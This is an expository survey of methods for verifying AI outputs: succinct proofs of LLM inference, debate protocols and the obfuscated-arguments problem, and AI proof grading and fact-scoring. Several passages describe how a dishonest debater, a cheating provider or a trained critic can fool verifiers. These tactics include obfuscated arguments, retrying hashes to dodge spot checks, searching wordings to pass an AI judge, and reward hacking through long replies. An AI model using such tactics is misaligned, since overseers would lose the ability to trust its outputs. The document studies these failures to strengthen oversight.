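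Many of these systems rely on a protocol called *sumcheck*, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. For example, let g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, using ordinary arithmetic rather than arithmetic modulo 2. The prover claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 10, but they add up to 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9.

1. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a function of x. The true answer is 7x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. To support the claim of 10, the prover has to send something else, such as 8x + 1.
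2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The prover's line gives 41 (the true value is 36), so the prover must now defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 41.
3. The verifier asks for g(5, y) as a function of y. The true answer is 16y + 10, but the prover again has to send a false line, such as 21y + 10.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, and works out that g(5, 3) = 58. The prover's line gives 73, so the verifier rejects.

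Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a cheating prover goes undetected only if a random number falls on a crossing. If the verifier picks from a billion numbers, the chance of this is at most two in a billion. The number of rounds grows slowly with the size of the sum, and a billion terms take about 30 rounds. This suits language models. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that matrix multiplication dominates these models' computation and that each entry of a matrix product is such a sum. For steps that are awkward to express as arithmetic, the prover shows that every input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.

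The prover can compute the random numbers by hashing the commitment, so the verifier doesn't have to be online to choose them. The numbers are unpredictable until the commitment is fixed. But a cheating prover can try again by changing an irrelevant detail and hashing the new commitment, so the method is safe only if each attempt has a tiny chance of escaping detection.

Succinct proofs could also help with very large formal proofs. Someone with a big enough machine could run Lean's kernel on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and attach a succinct proof that the kernel accepted it. A reader could then check the succinct proof on a laptop, without 500 gigabytes of memory, although producing it would take far more computation than running the kernel.

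### Proving which model wrote a reply

People who use a language model over the internet usually can't tell which model answered them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. A succinct proof can rule this out. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and later proves that a reply came from running those weights on the user's prompt.

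Until recently this was far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. It also cites an estimate that zkLLM, a faster system, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, assuming a separate proof for each token. Newer systems have faster provers and can prove a whole reply at once. The table gives speeds reported by Xia and colleagues and by Solberg (2026) in *Sable*. The systems differ in hardware, context length and security level, so the comparison is rough.

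| System | Model and parameters | Hardware | Tokens processed and proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 2.6 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 1.4 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | One H100 GPU | 111 |

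Proving runs of smaller models had become practical earlier. In the 2025 paper *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues reported proving a run of GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds.

Proving still takes much longer than running the model. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, and Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for that system. According to Xia and colleagues, the overhead arises mainly because the prover has to redo the model's arithmetic in a number system that AI chips are not built for and account for every intermediate value.

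The proofs are short only compared with the computation. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It also reveals some information about the weights, so Solberg intends it for models whose weights are public. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are only about 19 megabytes.

### What these proofs cover

Before proving anything, Sable needs an exact definition of "the model's output". Ordinary inference doesn't provide one because rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and has a single correct result for each input. On a standard test text, this version's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. For the two Qwen3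 models that Solberg tested, its scores on two benchmarks stay within 1.7 points of the original's, so quality suffers little. However, the proof covers only the whole-number version, so a provider that advertises the original model has not proved that it served the original.

The proofs also differ in what they cover. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the random sampling and the decision to stop. Under FlashProve's default policy, a proof checks only the one token that follows a window of 1,024 tokens. At 111 tokens per second, that takes about nine seconds for each output token checked. Solberg adds that if the provider cut a reply short, FlashProve would accept it as a shorter reply.

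Some systems save time by proving only a random part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a model's run into chunks, commits to the values at their boundaries and proves a sample of the chunks. On a small model, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all of them. But this is an ordinary spot check, because the method does not spread an error in one chunk to the others. In the paper's test with a 70-billion-parameter model, the sample had about a 2% chance (3/161) of including any particular bad chunk.

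A detection chance of about 2% is far too low to certify a single reply, though it could deter a provider who cheats routinely. A provider who corrupted one chunk in every reply would have a 95% chance of being caught within 160 independent audits. Even this deterrent requires that someone other than the provider make the random choices. If the provider derives them by hashing its own commitment, it can avoid a bad chunk on the first attempt about 98% of the time, and each retry takes only milliseconds. Solberg calculates an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, which is low enough to make retrying hopeless.

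*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) similarly trades soundness for speed. Its prover reveals only the values along a path through the network, which weakens soundness because a single path misses most of the computation. On Llama-2-7B, committing to the whole run takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model.

The user of a succinct proof also has to trust the protocol and the program that checks the proof, and formal proof helps here. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a protocol that comes with Lean proofs of many of its parts, including the soundness of sumcheck. These proofs contain no `sorry` and use only the standard axioms. Solberg reports that Lean proofs cover the completeness and soundness of the FlashProve protocol itself, but that its developers have only tested the programs that implement it.

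A proof of inference doesn't show that the model's reply is true. If a model outputs the claim that 391 is prime, the proof establishes only that the model produced that output. The claim is false, because 391 = 17 × 23. A provider could also run a second model as a judge and prove that it approved a report, which would rule out a forged approval, but the judge might still be wrong. A prover with access to the judge could try thousands of wordings in private and then supply a valid proof for the one that the judge approved.

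## Arguments in ordinary language, checked by debate

Succinct proofs and PCPs work only for claims that a computer can interpret exactly. People also ask AI systems whether a medicine works or whether a contract protects the buyer, and often only a person can judge the parts of the answer. If people can judge small claims reliably, they might be able to certify a large argument through *debate*. One AI system, the prover, usually called Alice, makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims. A second system, usually called Bob, chooses a subclaim to dispute. Alice then breaks that subclaim down further, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge, and whoever is right about it wins.

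*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. Alice submits a large code change, and Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step on that input. Bob disputes a step that calls a library, Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. A person can settle the debate by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the change.

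Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, where one example is counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to split her count, say into 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. There are only 10 primes from 50 to 99, so Bob disputes the 11, and Alice splits it again. After at most seven splits they are arguing about a single number, such as 91, which Alice counted as prime although it is 7 × 13. The judge only checks that the parts of each split add up to the count Alice split, and whether the final number is prime. For numbers of up to n bits, the debate takes n splits, while a full count would cover 2ⁿ numbers.

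They proved a general version of this for the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For each such problem, there is a fast judge who reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed that, for an input of n bits, the judge needs to read only a number of bits of the debate proportional to log n. For a function that a circuit of a million gates can compute, the judge reads about 23 bits.

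A single prover can also convince a verifier of any claim in PSPACE, but the known methods resemble sumcheck and need the whole computation written as explicit arithmetic. Nobody can write a person's judgement in that form. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this is why researchers added a second debater. The debate theorem still holds if some steps of the computation are questions to a person, whose answers the protocol treats as coming from a black box.

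However, perfect play is a large assumption. To win the argument about primes, Bob must know which half of Alice's count is wrong, so he must be able to count the primes in enormous ranges himself. The theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, which real AI systems don't have.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them. For instance, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. Under the new rules, the opponent can question a copy of the debater who does not know which branch the debate has followed, so the debater has to settle the meaning in advance, much as a commitment fixes the intermediate values in a succinct proof. A debater could also make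 subclaims that were each true but together suggested a false conclusion, so the new rules let the opponent dispute whether the subclaims support the answer.

They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody knows. The honest debater says that the number has smaller factors. Her evidence is the result of a fast test for primality, together with a proof that the test works: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never mistakes a prime for a composite number. The dishonest debater says that the number has no smaller factors, picks some number X and makes two claims:

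1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X, apart from possibly itself.

The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but she cannot say which. If she could tell for any X whether claim 1 was false, she could find the smaller factor by halving the range about a thousand times, and no known method can factor a number like this in practice. Her opponent can keep splitting the ranges, and nearly every range will contain no factor. He can also say that her proof has an error somewhere and that he doesn't know where.

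The problem has five premises:

1. A few errors are enough to make the dishonest argument fail. Here a single range that contains a factor would do.
2. The argument is too long for a random search to find an error.
3. Neither debater knows where the errors are.
4. Some honest arguments are also long and would also fail because of a few errors, and the dishonest debater can allege that they contain some.
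5. The honest debater cannot convince the judge that her opponent would be able to point to an error in her argument if it had one.

When all five hold, the judge hears much the same thing whether the argument is honest or dishonest. One debater says the argument is probably free of errors, and the other says it probably has one somewhere. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in a dishonest one.

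The RSA example probably fails on the fifth premise, so Barnes and Christiano do not expect it to be a problem in a real debate. The honest debater could explain that finding an error in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring, so her opponent's failure to find one is good evidence that there isn't one. They were more worried by their physics debates, which were about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they studied, and it would have the same form as an honest one. In their examples, the only apparent way to find the flaw was to check every step.

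The judge could not identify dishonest arguments by their length, because honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each when less than half complete. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on one of the final claims, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

These results show that obfuscation is possible in ordinary language, but not how common it is, because Barnes and Christiano were looking for arguments of this kind and give no rate. They were less sure the tactic was useful in debates without a fixed structure, because a dishonest debater had easier options, such as changing the subject.

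Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find its flaws. That requires the argument to be small, so that the search can cover most of it, or robust, so that it fails only if many steps are wrong. In complexity terms, debaters with limited computing power can certify only claims with a proof that a debater could write out and a fast, randomized checker could verify, rather than everything in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions have no such argument. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence even if the expert can't write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

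### Fifty studies or sixty-six

A *conjunctive argument* fails if any of its many steps fails. A *stable argument* has a conclusion that survives small changes in how likely its steps are to be true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two using a review of published research. Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the 99 published studies on it are correct and support it. Alice says 66 of them do. If the claim fails this standard, at most 49 studies are correct and support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 are bad. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of finding a bad one. If Alice instead says 50 studies support the claim, a single bad one can overturn the majority, and a random check may find it only 2% of the time. The table also includes a proof with 99 steps, all of them necessary.

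| What Alice says | Fewest false subclaims if her conclusion is wrong | Chance that one random check finds one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 steps of a proof are valid | 1 | 1% | 95 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 1 | 2% | 48 |
| 66 of 99 studies support the claim | 17 | 26% | 10 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability by replacing the correct answers to the subclaims with random ones, each wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may be related in any way. The argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, these replacements change its conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

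Suppose exactly one step of the 99-step proof is wrong, and each step is equally likely to be wrong. Each step is then wrong with probability 1/99, but the proof always fails, so ρ is 99. For the 66 studies, the worst case is that a random 17 are wrong. Each study is then wrong with probability 17/66, and the majority always disappears, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If people judge each subclaim wrongly 1% of the time, the conclusion about the studies is wrong at most 3.9% of the time, however their mistakes are related. For the proof, the same error rate guarantees only that the conclusion is wrong at most 99% of the time.

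The phrase "however their mistakes are related" comes from a correction. According to the paper's July 2026 version, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. The earlier definition used *conditional* probabilities, which depend on the answers to other subclaims. The corrected one uses *marginal* probabilities, the chance that each answer is wrong when considered by itself. Suppose that a random 17 of the 66 studies fail together 3.9% of the time and that none fails otherwise. Each study fails only 1% of the time, but once one has failed, any other has a 25% chance of having failed too. The corrected definition covers this case because the marginal probabilities change only slightly, whereas the earlier one left it out because the conditional probabilities change a lot. Mistakes in real research can easily cluster like this, for example when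 many studies use the same faulty method.

Stability doesn't help if the agreed standard is wrong. If journals rarely publish negative results, most published studies could support a medicine that doesn't work, and Bob could check all 66 and find nothing false.

### Writing the whole argument out

One reply to the problem is to stop breaking claims down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate* in 2024, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how it works. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review's plan is in ordinary language, and some steps require human judgement, such as deciding whether a study's methods have clear flaws.

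1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever the plan calls for a judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

Alice cannot hide an error where neither debater can find it, because Bob can carry out the same plan and compare the results line by line. The honest debater does little more work than the plan requires, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the plan is. In a version for judges whose answers to the same question vary, Alice predicts the probability of each answer, and the verifier tests a disputed prediction by asking the question several times.

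The drawback is that the record can be long, because a person must be able to judge every step. An AI system may answer a question in a few steps using patterns it learned from a vast amount of text, while an argument that spelled out those patterns for a person could be about as long as the text. Alice can write less if she gives a short argument in her own terms and expands only the step that Bob disputes, but Bob must then choose that step before he sees the expansions. If the short argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 smaller ones, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But if one of the original 1,000 is false and neither debater knows which, the argument is obfuscated again.

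### Bob gives odds

*Prover-estimator debate*, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the short arguments, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of finding the error.

1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches one drawn at random with Bob's probability.
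2. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims. She also bets that Bob's probability for the claim is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. These imply a new probability for the claim. Alice wins in proportion to the change if it went the way she bet, and loses if it went the other way.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that one. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

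Suppose Alice supports a false claim with nine subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. His probabilities correctly imply that the claim is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate of it is wrong by only 1/9. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1/81. She has almost nothing to gain, because she knows no better than Bob which subclaim is false.

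An honest Alice must also be able to beat a dishonest Bob. If Bob starts with a wrong probability, either he changes to correct ones at some point or the person contradicts him at the end, and Alice can bet on the change. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so this win outweighs her earlier losses. The argument must be stable, because otherwise Bob could move from a badly wrong estimate of a claim to only slightly wrong estimates of its subclaims, and Alice would win very little.

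The theorem covers debates with d levels. An argument counts as *provable* if Alice can answer every subclaim in it correctly.

- Completeness: if provable, ρ-stable arguments exist for nearly all questions, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all of them, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to the share of questions she answers correctly times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small number η.

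An Alice who is right 80% of the time can therefore get at most about 80% of the payoff an honest Alice can get, and training her to increase her payoff pushes her towards correct answers. Soundness does not depend on stability. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it, which makes debate less useful but does not let a false claim through.

Prover-estimator debate can improve greatly on picking subclaims at random. If six of nine subclaims are true and a majority is enough, ρ is 3. With five levels, Bob would catch a single hidden error in about one of every 9⁵ = 59,049 debates if he picked subclaims at random, while prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after a number of debates proportional to 3⁵ = 243.

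Bob's effort is harder to assess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as comparable to Alice's, but their bound on it grows in proportion to 2³𐞥 for q subclaims, which is already 134 million when q is 9. The bound also grows with 1/η². The proof finds Bob's strategy by a procedure that needs the correct answers, which may take exponential computing power to obtain. It therefore shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but he would still have to be found through training. His best strategy also depends on Alice's, and the guarantee is an average over many questions, so it does not ensure that any single answer is correct.

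### Choosing what to check

Li and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote the July correction's fix, remove several of these limits. In their protocol, Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of answers whose change would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He minimizes the sum of all the weights, which is a linear programming problem like the workshop's. This minimum is the *fractional block sensitivity*, which equals the ρ in the definition of stability.

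Bob gives each of the 66 studies a weight of 1/17 and each of the other 33 a weight of zero. Reversing the majority takes at least 17 changes among the 66, so any set of changes that reverses it has a combined weight of at least 1. The weights of all the studies add up to 66/17. If that total exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately because her argument is too sensitive. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

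If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would reverse it, so the weights of those answers add up to at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds at each level, so after d levels he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Bob only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them is false. The guarantee holds for each claim, and honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

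Checking one answer can still require many human judgements. With ρ = 4 and five levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, so a 95% chance of catching it may take about 3,070 debates, each ending with a person's judgement. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion final claims in a full argument with 99 subclaims at each step.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. When the best argument for a claim has sensitivity ρ at every step, any such protocol needs a number of judgements proportional to ρᵈ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left open whether stability was necessary, and within this framework it is. If only people can judge the steps of a long conjunctive argument, they have to check nearly every one. Formal proofs are conjunctive too, but a kernel can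 check every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the others.

The theorem also assumes that composition is settled, meaning that everyone has agreed on the rule for combining subclaims and that the rule gives the right answer whenever the subclaims are right. Majority rule among published studies can give the wrong answer even when every subclaim about the individual studies is right, and in ordinary arguments people often disagree about the rule itself.

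### Without a second debater

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, so they look for interactive proofs with a single prover that still work when the computation includes questions to a person or a database. According to a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, not every computation can have such a proof. If the outcome depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

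Li and colleagues found protocols for two special cases. In the first, the computation is *robust*, meaning that the result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. The verifier can then spot-check the answers, using a number of questions proportional to 1/ε. For example, if changing the result takes more than 1% of 10,000 human judgements, checking a few hundred may be enough. This protocol is secure against cheaters with limited computing power. Protection against cheaters with unlimited computing power takes more rounds, and also more questions if later questions depend on earlier answers. In the second case, the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, which gives them enough structure that a single question suffices. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but they doubt that human judgement can be, since this would amount to reading the code that produces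 it.

Chen and colleagues argue that computations relying on human judgement ought to be robust, because people make mistakes, and that taking the majority answer from several people can help. Majority voting protects against judges' occasional errors, but it does not make every task robust. It would fail on their opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. A drafter can do great harm with one phrase, and even if ten people judge every passage perfectly, that phrase affects only a tiny share of their answers. The protocol also requires a fixed description of the whole computation at the start, which few ordinary arguments have.

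### When the judge makes mistakes

In these models, human judgements are correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead treat the person as a verifier who may misread a correct answer. The person questions a language model about a fixed claim, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. The number required depends on two bounds:

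- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, however the model answers.
- c is the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly.

A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The person multiplies these bounds over all the passed checks and accepts the claim when the product falls to a chosen level δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers and the rounds depend on each other. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of c times the probability that the model answers adequately. Requiring more checks therefore reduces the risk of accepting a false claim but makes a true claim more likely to fail.

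The main example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. An organiser lists everything the schedule has to satisfy, such as that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap, and checks random items against the records. Suppose the list has 100 items and the organiser carries out 99% of checks correctly. If only one item is violated, q is 0.99, and reducing the risk of accepting the schedule to 5% takes 302 random checks. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes all of them is then less than 5%. Checking each item once would be much better. The claim that the schedule has no conflicts is conjunctive, and questioning the model does not change that.

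The method works well when each check has a good chance of exposing any error. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, the person can pick a random column x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. If C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with one direct multiplication, given the same total effort. The five tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. For direct multiplication the figures are 6.2% and 94%, so it exceeds a 5% limit on false acceptance. But they assumed how demanding each task is for a person rather than measuring it. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, it would meet the limit too.

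Real judges may be much less reliable than that. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied so widely that their combined verdict was unreliable.

### How often does obfuscation happen?

Critics of this research point out that none of the theorems shows how often debaters would produce obfuscated arguments in practice, or how many important questions have stable ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debates are likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings, because it arose naturally in Barnes and Christiano's experiments. They also list finding stable arguments in messy, informal debates as an open problem. A direct test would use questions whose answers both debaters know, and count how often the honest debater loses because neither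 can find the flaw in the dishonest debater's argument. Recent experiments mostly measure whether debate improves verdicts, which is only indirect evidence, since a judge can also go wrong by accepting a bad argument whose flaw is easy to see.

Debate seems to help people judge more accurately. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on questions about scientific and technological discoveries, in which debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker AI models in the same role did not improve. The human judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, which is far too often to certify that work is correct.

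Style can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or a framing that leaned on early information. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it defended the right suspect or the wrong one. The effect may be smaller for typical rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the change of style had swayed at least one AI judge.

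Results from training are similarly mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found debate useful for scoring a stronger model's answers. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models with AI judges and reports that debate made them less likely to earn rewards without doing the task properly. But in preliminary runs without limits on the critic's reply, the critic soon learned to win by writing long replies, which the judge favoured. Even when the researchers gave the critic the correct answers, it was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. This difficulty is separate from obfuscation, because the critic knew the answer and still had trouble conveying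 it.

A verifier's acceptance of an answer after questioning can still be informative if the verifier knows the subject. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 question the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without revision, and 84.2% of those were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder and broader test, the difference disappeared or reversed for some weaker pairs of models. Sedoc and colleagues say that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not apply to such dialogues, because no theorem bounds the mistakes either model may make.

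## Research and writing: true parts, false whole

An obfuscated argument contains a false step, even if neither debater can find it. Some bad work has no false step at all. Written mathematics, the nearest relative of formal proof, has simple examples. Here is a short "proof" that n² − 1 is a multiple of 3 for every whole number n:

1. If n = 3k + 1, then n² − 1 = 9k² + 6k, which is a multiple of 3.
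2. If n = 3k + 2, then n² − 1 = 9k² + 12k + 3, which is a multiple of 3.

Both lines are correct, but the conclusion is false, since n = 3 gives 8. The proof leaves out the multiples of 3, and a referee who checks it line by line finds no error because no line covers them. Lean would reject this proof, because a formal proof by cases must also prove that the cases cover every possibility. Authors usually leave that claim unstated in ordinary writing.

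Definitions can cause similar trouble if they shift between sections. Suppose section 2 of a paper defines the natural numbers as starting from 1 and proves a lemma that m × n ≥ m for all natural numbers m and n. Section 5, perhaps written by another AI agent, starts them from 0 and applies the lemma to m = 5 and n = 0, which gives 0 ≥ 5. The lemma is true under section 2's definition, and section 5 applies it exactly as written. A reviewer who has the lemma but not that definition will accept the step.

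### Grading proofs step by step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI systems grade the steps of written proofs. They took 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. They kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, and human experts spent over 500 hours grading every step. A step failed if it contained a mistake, lacked support or relied on an earlier mistake. The experts passed 58% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

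Pandit and colleagues then gave the same solutions to 29 AI graders. The scores below combine the share of correct work a grader passes with the share of wrong work it rejects. Random guessing scores 50, and passing everything scores 0.

| Grader | Single steps | Whole solutions | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
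| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Whole solutions look easier to grade because a grader can reject a bad solution for the wrong reason. The weak graders did badly because they passed almost every step. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, for instance, accepted Claude Sonnet 4's proof by cases about a real number α. The proof included the case α = m + β with m odd and β at least 2/3, but omitted even m with β below 1/3. The human experts assigned this omission to the step that introduced the cases. A grader that checked at every such step whether the list of cases was complete could have found it.

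These graders are from 2025 or earlier, and current models are probably better. When Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on single steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote of up to 16 quick gradings by the smaller gpt-oss model made almost no difference, probably in part because repeated gradings by one model miss the same errors.

Better grading of steps does not help if the error lies between two sections and the grader has only one of them. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system that writes long proofs in sections and therefore reviews them at two levels. A local reviewer compares each section with its assigned task and the earlier sections it depends on. A global verifier then reads the original problem and the whole proof as one argument. Lin and colleagues explain that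 individually plausible sections can fail together because one uses another's result under the wrong assumptions, a definition changes, a case is missing or the conclusion differs from the theorem in the original problem. A claim that a local reviewer accepted only conditionally can also become unconditional in the assembled proof. In the global review, one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, whatever the majority verdict.

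On a benchmark of 300 theorems from computer science papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% on its own and 54.0% inside this system. The gain reflects the whole system, so the contribution of the global reading is unknown. The reading doesn't guarantee a correct proof, since the benchmark's automated grader still rejected 46% of the final proofs. Lin and colleagues also ran the system with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which gave them two proofs of each theorem to choose between. Using Gemini 3.7 Flash's critiques to choose raised the score to 71.0%, compared with 64.7% using Gemini 3.1 Pro's own verifier.

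### Scoring a text fact by fact

Factual writing has no kernel, but people have tried to check it in a similar way. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which uses a language model to split a text into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A checker compares each fact with a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is

FActScore = supported facts ÷ all facts in the text.

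A biography with 40 facts, of which Wikipedia supports 38, scores 95%.

Splitting a claim helps when the error is in one of its parts. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a gene variant increases the production of one protein, alters another, and thereby causes certain neurons to degenerate. A checker marked the whole sentence as supported, apparently because the first two parts were true. After the split, it rejected the third part.

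However, true facts can combine into a false text, so the score is not always a good measure of the whole. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) shows this with a biography of Dick Hanley written by a Llama 2 chat model. Wikipedia lists both a swimmer and an American football figure by that name. The biography presents one man who was born in 1936, the swimmer's birth year, and died in 1970, the football figure's death year. Wikipedia supports each fact for one Dick Hanley or the other, so the text scores 100% although no such man existed.

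To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people in Wikipedia share, 4.6 people per name on average. They gave language models up to five relevant Wikipedia passages for each name and asked for a biography. They also devised a stricter score, D-FActScore, which works as follows:

1. Group the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person.
2. Find the real person who best matches each group.
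3. Check every fact in the group against that person's page only.

Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models. Switching from the original score to the stricter one lowered Llama's result from 94.8% to 78.4%, Tulu 2's from 91.9% to 83.2% and ChatGPT's from 98.3% to 92.1%. It also put Llama below Tulu 2. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which made its individual facts accurate, but it was worse at distinguishing between people. These models are now three generations old or more, but the flaw in the original score doesn't depend on which model writes the text.

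### True events in a false order

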